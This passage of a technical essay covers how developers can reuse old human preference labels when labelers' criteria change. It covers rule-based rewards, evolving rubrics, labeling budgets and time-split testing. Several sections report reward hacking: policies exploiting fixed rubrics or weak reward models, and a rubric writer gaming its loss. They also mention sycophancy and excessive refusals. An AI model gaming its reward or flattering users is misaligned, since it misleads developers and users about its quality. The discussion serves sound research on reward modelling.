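In the headache example, suppose a model judges perfectly under any criteria but is still given the old ones. It scores A 0.5 points above B, although B should now be 1 point ahead. The whole 1.5-point error comes from the outdated criteria, and updating them removes it.

To test whether models use such text, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to create more than 20,000 judgments in which changing the criterion reverses the preferred response. For an essay on pineapple pizza, for example, one criterion favors verified facts about nutrition and history, and the other favors coverage of the food industry's economics. A 7-billion-parameter reward model was right 51.0% of the time without the criterion and 86.7% with it. Further training on such reversals raised its accuracy with the criterion to 98.5%.

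These questions were deliberately easy to judge once the model knew the criterion. On another data set where the context matters, the trained model reached 78.7%. Choosing between two criteria is also easier than weighing them by an exact ratio. A developer who writes "caution now counts twice as much as helpfulness" should check the model's win rates on pairs with different gains and losses in caution and helpfulness.

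OpenAI's rule-based rewards keep the numbers outside the text. Mu and colleagues broke their safety policy into short yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

reward = ordinary reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Written rules determine how responses should rank. For a request the model should refuse, a brief, polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above unsafe content. The team generated responses of each kind and fitted the weights to minimize

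max(0, 1 + reward of the worse response − reward of the better one)

The penalty is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. There are only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop.

"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" includes a rule that treats extra content in a refusal as a fault. OpenAI's later safe-completions approach favors refusals that add safe, general information. A developer making that change could reverse the rule and refit the weights without rechecking which responses contain extra content.

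Mu and colleagues tested the rules on a reward model trained on outdated safety data. Adding the rules made the resulting policy safer and cut its excessive refusals by 10%. This is useful evidence because the data were actually outdated, rather than made so in a simulation, but it comes from only one outdated dataset and one model size.

In the main test, which started from a reward model without safety data, human evaluators found that the policy with the rules gave safe responses 97% of the time and avoided refusing safe requests just as often. A policy trained on human safety comparisons scored 100% and 85% on the same measures. The policy with the rules was slightly less safe but struck a better balance between the two.

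The method depends on statements that a model can judge reliably. The largest grader was 94% accurate on average, but only 83% accurate on whether a response fully complied with a request. The smallest was right 44% of the time. A grader may also struggle when a rule is irrelevant to the conversation. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of applying a rule about animal protection to responses about cybercrime. Subjective qualities are even harder to judge. Mu and colleagues suggest combining rules with human comparisons for tasks such as essay writing, where it is hard to write down everything that makes a response good.

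### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric extends this approach to individual prompts. It lists weighted criteria for a good answer, and a model checks the policy's answer against each one. The reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total positive weight. A fixed rubric can become less useful as the policy learns to exploit it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained policy beat its starting model under the rubric but lost when judges compared their answers without the rubric. The rubric had rewarded complete coverage more than it penalized wordiness and factual errors.

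*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier version, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and writes new criteria with weights. For example, if a question is about detecting carbon dioxide, a human-written rubric might reward a response only for saying that limewater turns milky, and would not cover an irrelevant remark about solubility that the policy had started to add.

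The error in each training step is provably at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. In an experiment, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics to 55.0%. With a correction for response length, the gain was smaller, from 28.0% to 30.4%.

Other methods respond to the policy in similar ways. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training models to do research, adds criteria that penalize bad habits, such as answering in Python code when nobody asked for it. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the policy and a rubric writer together at every step, while *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches between training one and the other depending on how informative the rewards are.

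All of these rubrics adapt to the policy's behavior rather than to changes in what labelers want, and they can introduce drift themselves. Suppose a rubric gives 2 points for listing who should avoid a painkiller and 1 point for naming a dose. If a model adds two 1-point criteria for further dosing details, dosing now outweighs the warning by 3 points to 2, although no labeler asked for that change.

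A rubric writer could also lower its training loss by producing meaningless text, according to *ARCO* (2026), which trains AI agents on long tasks. *ARCO* adds a penalty that keeps new rubrics close to the original wording. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step. This makes the rubric harder to exploit without adding criteria.

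Developers can keep human control over a changing rubric by scoring the anchor items under each new version. If the higher-scoring outputs differ from the ones current labelers prefer, developers should reject the added criteria or adjust their weights.

### When a quality changes its meaning

Every method here keeps something fixed, and that can become wrong when labelers change what they mean by a quality. In the earlier example, labelers came to see lists of who should avoid a painkiller as padding. They then found output C less helpful, but their weights stayed at 1 and 0.5. A developer who kept the old helpfulness scores would wrongly infer a negative weight on caution.

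The refitted weight on caution is −0.5, which also makes predictions wrong for outputs that contain no lists. For a pair with the difference (+1, −3), the refitted weights predict that the less cautious output will win 92% of the time, but labelers choose it only 38% of the time. A warning sign is that different kinds of pairs imply different weights. Here, pairs with lists imply −0.5 for caution and all other pairs imply 0.5.

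The developer can find the outdated scorer by asking labelers about one quality at a time. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) uses such questions for features whose importance depends on the situation. People see two situations and choose the one that better respects a single feature. The method learns each feature separately, so people don't have to answer more questions about unaffected features. The same questions would work when criteria change over time. If current labelers call A more helpful than C but still call C more cautious, the developer should retrain the helpfulness scorer on new labels for answers with lists and can keep the caution scorer.

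People can relabel data fairly well after the meaning of a criterion changes, because they apply the words as they now understand them. A model given the old guidelines and examples will reproduce the old meaning. Editing the guidelines or examples helps only if someone notices the change and can describe it. For example, the instruction "prefer the more helpful answer" would read the same before and after labelers turned against the lists.

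Narrow factual statements are more durable. "The answer lists who should avoid the drug" is true of output C whatever labelers think of such lists. If labelers come to dislike these lists, only the weight on that statement has to change, and the old checks remain valid. But this approach needs more statements, each with a weight to estimate, and someone has to think of the relevant statement before the archive can be scored on it.

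## Collecting new labels and testing the retrained model

Every method for reusing old comparisons needs some new ones, because only current labelers can show how much weight they now give each criterion. New labels cost money, so a developer has to decide how many to collect and on which pairs.

### How many labels a question takes

In the headache example, labelers once chose output A over output B 62% of the time and now choose it 27% of the time. A developer who knows only the old figure can discover the reversal cheaply. For an 80% chance of detecting that A no longer wins half the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of fresh labels is

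n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.27 × 0.73)) / (0.5 − 0.27)]² ≈ 35

Estimating A's win rate to within 3 percentage points takes far more:

n = 1.96² × 0.27 × 0.73 / 0.03² ≈ 840

At $1 to $10 per human comparison, 35 labels cost $35 to $350, and 840 labels cost $840 to $8,400. A developer can therefore check many kinds of pairs for large reversals but can measure only a few kinds precisely. Narrow reversals are also expensive to detect, since the first formula would give about 780 labels if A's true win rate were 45%.

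Both formulas assume independent labels, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each labeler judges k pairs and those answers have correlation ρ, the required number of labels grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With 30 answers per labeler and a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises from 840 labels to about 3,280, collected from roughly 110 people. With five answers per labeler, it rises only to about 1,180 labels, but they have to come from 235 people.

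A bias that all labelers share is worse, because hiring more of them doesn't reduce it. If A's true win rate is 27% and a new question makes every labeler 8 percentage points more likely to choose A, the estimate from 840 labels will be about 35%, give or take 3 points. That interval looks precise but excludes the true rate.

The way labels are collected can easily bias them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed how people compared the paths of a simulated vehicle without changing the rewards for each path. Training people to follow a rule, or showing them the numbers behind it, brought their choices close to whichever rule the researchers wanted. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some cases. A developer who wants to compare new labels with old ones should therefore keep the training, the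 screen and the question the same.

### Which pairs to label

The most informative pairs for finding an exchange rate are tradeoff pairs whose large gains and losses nearly cancel out. At the present weights of 1 on helpfulness and 2 on caution, the information formula gives these values:

| Difference (helpfulness, caution) | A wins | Information about the caution weight, per label |
|---|---|---|
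| (+4, −2) | 50% | 1.00 |
| (+2, −1) | 50% | 0.25 |
| (+1, −1) | 27% | 0.20 |
| (+4, −1) | 88% | 0.10 |
| (+1, +1) | 95% | 0.05 |
| (+1, 0) | 73% | 0 |

Balanced pairs also rule out carelessness as an explanation for drift. Carelessness pulls win rates toward 50%, so it can't explain why a pair that started at 50% moved away from it.

The developer doesn't know the present exchange rate in advance and has to search for it in stages. A budget of 1,000 labels could go as follows:

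1. **Locate the rate (175 labels).** Collect 35 labels on each of five kinds of anchor items, which switch at exchange rates of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. In the example, A wins about 27% of the pairs that switch at 1 and 88% of those that switch at 4, so the present rate lies between 1 and 4.
2. **Measure it (400 labels).** Use new pairs that switch near 2, such as (+2, −1). These fix the rate to within about 0.2.
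3. **Fill a gap in the archive (225 labels).** Generate outputs that differ in a quality the old pairs never tested. If they differ by one point in that quality alone and its true weight is 1, the standard error will be about 0.15.
4. **Look for surprises (200 labels).** Draw pairs at random.

The plan includes random pairs because a developer who asks only about close calls can miss a change elsewhere. *Active learning with evolving streaming data* (Žliobaite, Bifet and colleagues, 2011) pointed out this weakness in programs that request labels only for the cases where their predictions are least certain. For example, if labelers start to see lists of who should avoid a painkiller as padding, their preference in a dominance pair reverses, and a plan made up entirely of balanced tradeoffs would never include such a pair.

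Random pairs also give an unbiased estimate of how often verdicts change overall. *Fase-AL* (2020) describes a strategy that trains a classifier on both random and chosen cases but uses only the random ones to detect drift. The labeling rate can also vary over time. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), a survey, describes methods that label more cases when a drift detector gives a warning. One of them then labels fewer cases than normal for a while, which helps offset the increase.

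### Whether choosing pairs is worth the trouble

Active selection, in which an algorithm picks informative pairs to label, can save many labels when the unknown is small and well defined. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* compared three ways of choosing questions in a simulation of a person working with a robot. Random questions took 958 answers to reduce errors in predicted preferences to 10%. Questions that maximized expected information took 563, and a method that also concentrated on close calls took 413, saving about 18 hours of a person's time. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, for logistic models such as Bradley–Terry, its selection method needs close to the minimum number of labels, up to a constant that depends on how lopsided the pairs can be.

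The evidence from language models is less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained with DPO on fresh outputs labeled by reward models and GPT-5 models. Actively selecting which pairs to label barely improved win rates over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help the weakest model, Gemma-2B, which lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs.

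This result is weak evidence against labeling balanced tradeoff pairs, because the method Oh and colleagues tested favors pairs whose implied rewards differ the most, the opposite of what a developer needs to measure an exchange rate, and because their labelers' criteria stayed the same. But the result is a good reason to try random pairs first when the aim is general improvement.

AI judges could supply more labels for the same money, but actively selecting which pairs they label can stop their biases from canceling out. For example, a judge might overstate A's win rate by 10 points in tradeoff pairs and understate it by 10 points in dominance pairs. If the two types are equally common, the errors cancel in a random sample and the judge seems accurate on average. But a developer who sends it only tradeoff pairs gets the full 10-point bias toward helpfulness.

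Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, deal with this by estimating people's weights and the judge's bias together, with some trusted human labels to tell them apart. The information left about people's weights is

effective information = H − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

H is the information the labels would give if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how far the two overlap. With one weight and one bias, if H = 100, D = 100 and C = 60, 64 of the 100 units of information remain when the bias is unknown. Pairs that look informative can therefore be poor choices if the judge's bias would produce the same answers.

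Du and colleagues tested their method on human votes from Chatbot Arena with 17 AI judges. Choosing pairs by effective information reduced average regret by 29.1% compared with choosing them by H. Their theory assumes independent labels and requires a good description of the form the bias takes. They show that errors in a learned description can eliminate the advantage.

### When a stored answer prevents new questions

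An archive of old labels can keep a developer from noticing that labelers' criteria have changed, because it can make asking them again seem unnecessary. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, using AI agents that keep written notes on what each user likes. Some agents could ask a question before acting, some received a correction after a mistake, and some had both.

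Language models played the users. In one set of tasks, 40 users asked a robot to fetch or place objects, for example to bring their favorite drink. In the other, 20 users asked for help with shopping. After the agents had learned these users' preferences, the researchers changed the preferences, for example from Coke to Sprite, and gave the agents another period of learning. The agents then took a test without feedback. They completed these percentages of tasks correctly before and after the change:

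| Agent | Robot, before | Robot, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the robot tasks, the agent that only asked beforehand ended up doing worse than an agent with no memory. Once its notes contained an answer, requests no longer seemed ambiguous, so it rarely asked again even though it was regularly wrong. In the shopping tasks, the same agent beat the one without memory but trailed the agents that received corrections by at least 11 points.

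Liang and colleagues also proved that if preferences switch K times, an agent that receives no corrections can keep making mistakes indefinitely, while one that updates after its first mistake following each switch makes only about K mistakes. The proof assumes that each correction reveals the right action, and the simulated users reliably gave corrections. Real users may accept the wrong drink without correcting the agent.

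A large preference archive carries the same risk, since an active selection method that counts old information can treat an outdated weight as settled. The developer should therefore repeat some questions on a fixed schedule, even when the archive appears to settle them. Thirty-five labels per kind of tradeoff pair are enough to detect a reversal as large as the one in the headache example. User complaints can serve as corrections between checks, but they come mostly from people who noticed a problem.

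### How developers refresh their data

Developers already collect new comparisons regularly, mainly because the policy's outputs change. *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early example in which Meta collected human labels weekly and gathered comparisons of the latest model's outputs before each round of tuning.

A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) described six rounds of training. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far but used mainly the latest batches for DPO, since the responses in them were closer to what the current policy would write. Using mainly recent batches for DPO wouldn't have kept stale criteria out of the policy, because the reward model, trained on all the data, picked the best of typically 10 to 30 outputs per prompt for supervised training.

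Meta trained Llama 3 only on comparisons in which labelers called the chosen output "better" or "significantly better" than the other. This probably removed many pairs in which the two outputs had different strengths that roughly balanced. A developer can leave such pairs out of training but keep them to measure how much of one quality labelers will trade for another.

More recent reports describe similar cycles. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) developed 15 versions of a model for Meta's social chat products, adding new comparisons as they went. In one trial with users, they kept the starting model the same and varied only the prompts for reinforcement learning. Prompts from the latest model's conversations raised their measure of how much people used the product by 10.6% more than prompts from earlier versions did. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model that operates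 computers, with new demonstrations and tasks in each cycle that target the current model's mistakes.

*Qwen-CUA* also restarts supervised training from the same early checkpoint each time, instead of continuing from the previous agent. Its tasks have checkable answers, but the practice would be useful after a change in labelers' criteria, because a policy keeps the old preferences it learned in its parameters even if the developer deletes the labels. Restarting from a checkpoint that predates those labels removes the old preferences.

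Labeling contracts limit how fast a developer can respond to a change in criteria. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a typical small contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. Teams often discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems, and vendors may plan their workforce weeks or months ahead. A developer who discovers a change in week 5 may have to finish the contract under the old instructions.

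Regular batches can also reveal a change in criteria, but only if they include anchor items.

### Testing on later labels

The usual way to test a reward model is on a held-out random sample of the data. After a change in criteria, this sample contains the same mixture of old and new labels as the training set. In the earlier example with 900 old labels and 100 new ones, a reward model that prefers A scores about 59% on such a sample but only 27% on the new labels alone.

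A better test trains the model on earlier periods and tests it on later ones. Nie and colleagues report this for four batches of comparisons from late 2024. Labelers had judged replies in recorded conversations, and the table gives each reward model's accuracy in percent:

| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
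| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Each model did well on periods it had trained on and much worse on the next one. On labels from live chats, the September model's score fell from 61% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Someone who saw only the December model's scores of about 74% would probably overestimate how well it would do in January.

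The drop probably doesn't come mainly from a change in criteria. Nie and colleagues kept the labeling guidelines nearly constant, and training on later batches didn't lower the model's accuracy on earlier ones. If labelers had reversed many of their judgments, that accuracy would probably have fallen, unless the model could tell from the outputs' style which period they came from. A time-split test can show that old data predict new labels poorly, but the developer needs anchors to find out why.

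Evidence from other kinds of tests also favors testing in chronological order. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how well 19 language models handled dated material from 12 data sets, such as news questions and patents, and then predicted each model's score in the next period. Predictions based on the latest score alone had smaller errors than predictions based on the average of all past scores, by about a third for yearly data and a fifth for monthly data. These tests measured ability rather than preference, so the size of the benefit may be different for preference data. A developer should still report accuracy for each period separately.

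### Building a test for tradeoffs

The developer also has to report test results for tradeoff pairs separately from dominance pairs, and a random sample contains too few tradeoff pairs. If 15% of pairs are tradeoffs, the developer would have to label 5,600 random pairs to get 840 tradeoff pairs. Selecting tradeoff pairs deliberately requires fewer labels, but the developer then has to weight the results by the actual share of tradeoff pairs when calculating an overall score.

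Accuracy is a poor measure for these pairs because even a perfect model is right only 50% of the time when labelers are evenly split. The developer should instead compare predicted and observed win rates. If the model predicts that labelers will choose A 62% of the time and they choose it 27% of the time, the prediction is clearly wrong.

Collecting several labels per pair makes a test more sensitive, but keeping only the pairs with unanimous labels distorts the results. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. On a test with one randomly chosen label per pair, training raised the reward model's accuracy by at most about one point, from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three people agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. But if labelers prefer A to B 27% of the time, three independent labelers will agree only 41% of the time, and 95% of those agreements will favor B.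 Keeping only unanimous pairs would therefore drop most such pairs and make B look far more popular than it is.

### Rechecking old limits

Developers set many thresholds from past data, such as the score below which a system treats an answer as unsafe. These thresholds can become outdated even if the reward model is retrained well. In Llama 2, the reward came from the safety model if the prompt was risky or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and from the helpfulness model otherwise. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe (its precision), and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe answers (its recall).

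New criteria can change both precision and recall. Suppose labelers used to consider 200 out of 1,000 answers unsafe, and the limit would flag about 124 answers, 110 of them correctly. If labelers now consider another 100 answers unsafe, including 10 that the limit already flags, precision rises from 89% to 97%, but recall falls from 55% to 40%. A developer who checked only precision would think the limit had improved.

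Retraining alone can also change what a score limit means. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so a new reward model could score every answer two points higher than the old one. The developer therefore has to choose the limit again on new labels after each retraining.

Limits on training progress also need to be rechecked when the reward model is retrained. Nie and colleagues decided to keep a new version's win rate over the old one, as scored by the reward model, below 65%. They chose this limit after one version reached 70.7% on user conversations while a measure of engagement fell by 2.9%. The limit is based on a few releases of one product, and it could be too strict or too loose for a new reward model or a different mix of prompts.

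### Comparing the alternatives

The developer should compare the retrained model with two baselines, one trained on all the data and one trained only on recent data. A method for reusing old labels is worthwhile if the retrained model performs nearly as well as the recent-only model on tradeoff pairs and nearly as well as the all-data model on all other pairs. If it does worse than one of the baselines on both kinds of pairs, the developer should use that simpler model.

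Training only on recent data can unexpectedly make a model worse at some tasks. Early versions of Llama 2 learned only from the best outputs of the preceding version, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta fixed the problem by adding back the best outputs from all earlier versions. Labelers' criteria had not necessarily changed, and the omitted examples were still useful rather than stale.

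The final test should use the policy's own outputs. Current labelers can compare the new policy with both baselines without knowing which is which, and the developer can also run standard capability tests. Oh and colleagues found that policies trained against a weak reward model could win more than 90% of comparisons judged by that model, yet score over 10 points lower on general benchmarks. Any quality that labelers have started to care about needs its own test, since general tests can miss it, as they missed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update.

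These are the signs of the main failures:

| Failure | How it shows up |
|---|---|
| Old labels still dominate | The retrained model loses to the recent-only model on new tradeoff pairs |
| The developer dropped too much old data | The all-data model wins on dominance pairs or rare skills, and results vary widely between training runs |
| The data never tested a quality | Its weight has a very large standard error, and predictions fail on new pairs that differ in it |
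| The policy's outputs changed, but criteria did not | Accuracy drops on new outputs while answers on anchors stay the same |
| Labelers share a bias | Win rates agree within one team but differ for a separate team, or under another wording of the question |
| Active selection missed a change | Random pairs contain reversals that the chosen pairs don't |
| A limit is out of date | Rankings look right, but the share of unsafe answers caught falls on fresh labels |
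| The policy exploits the reward model | The reward model's preference for the new policy grows while people's preference doesn't |
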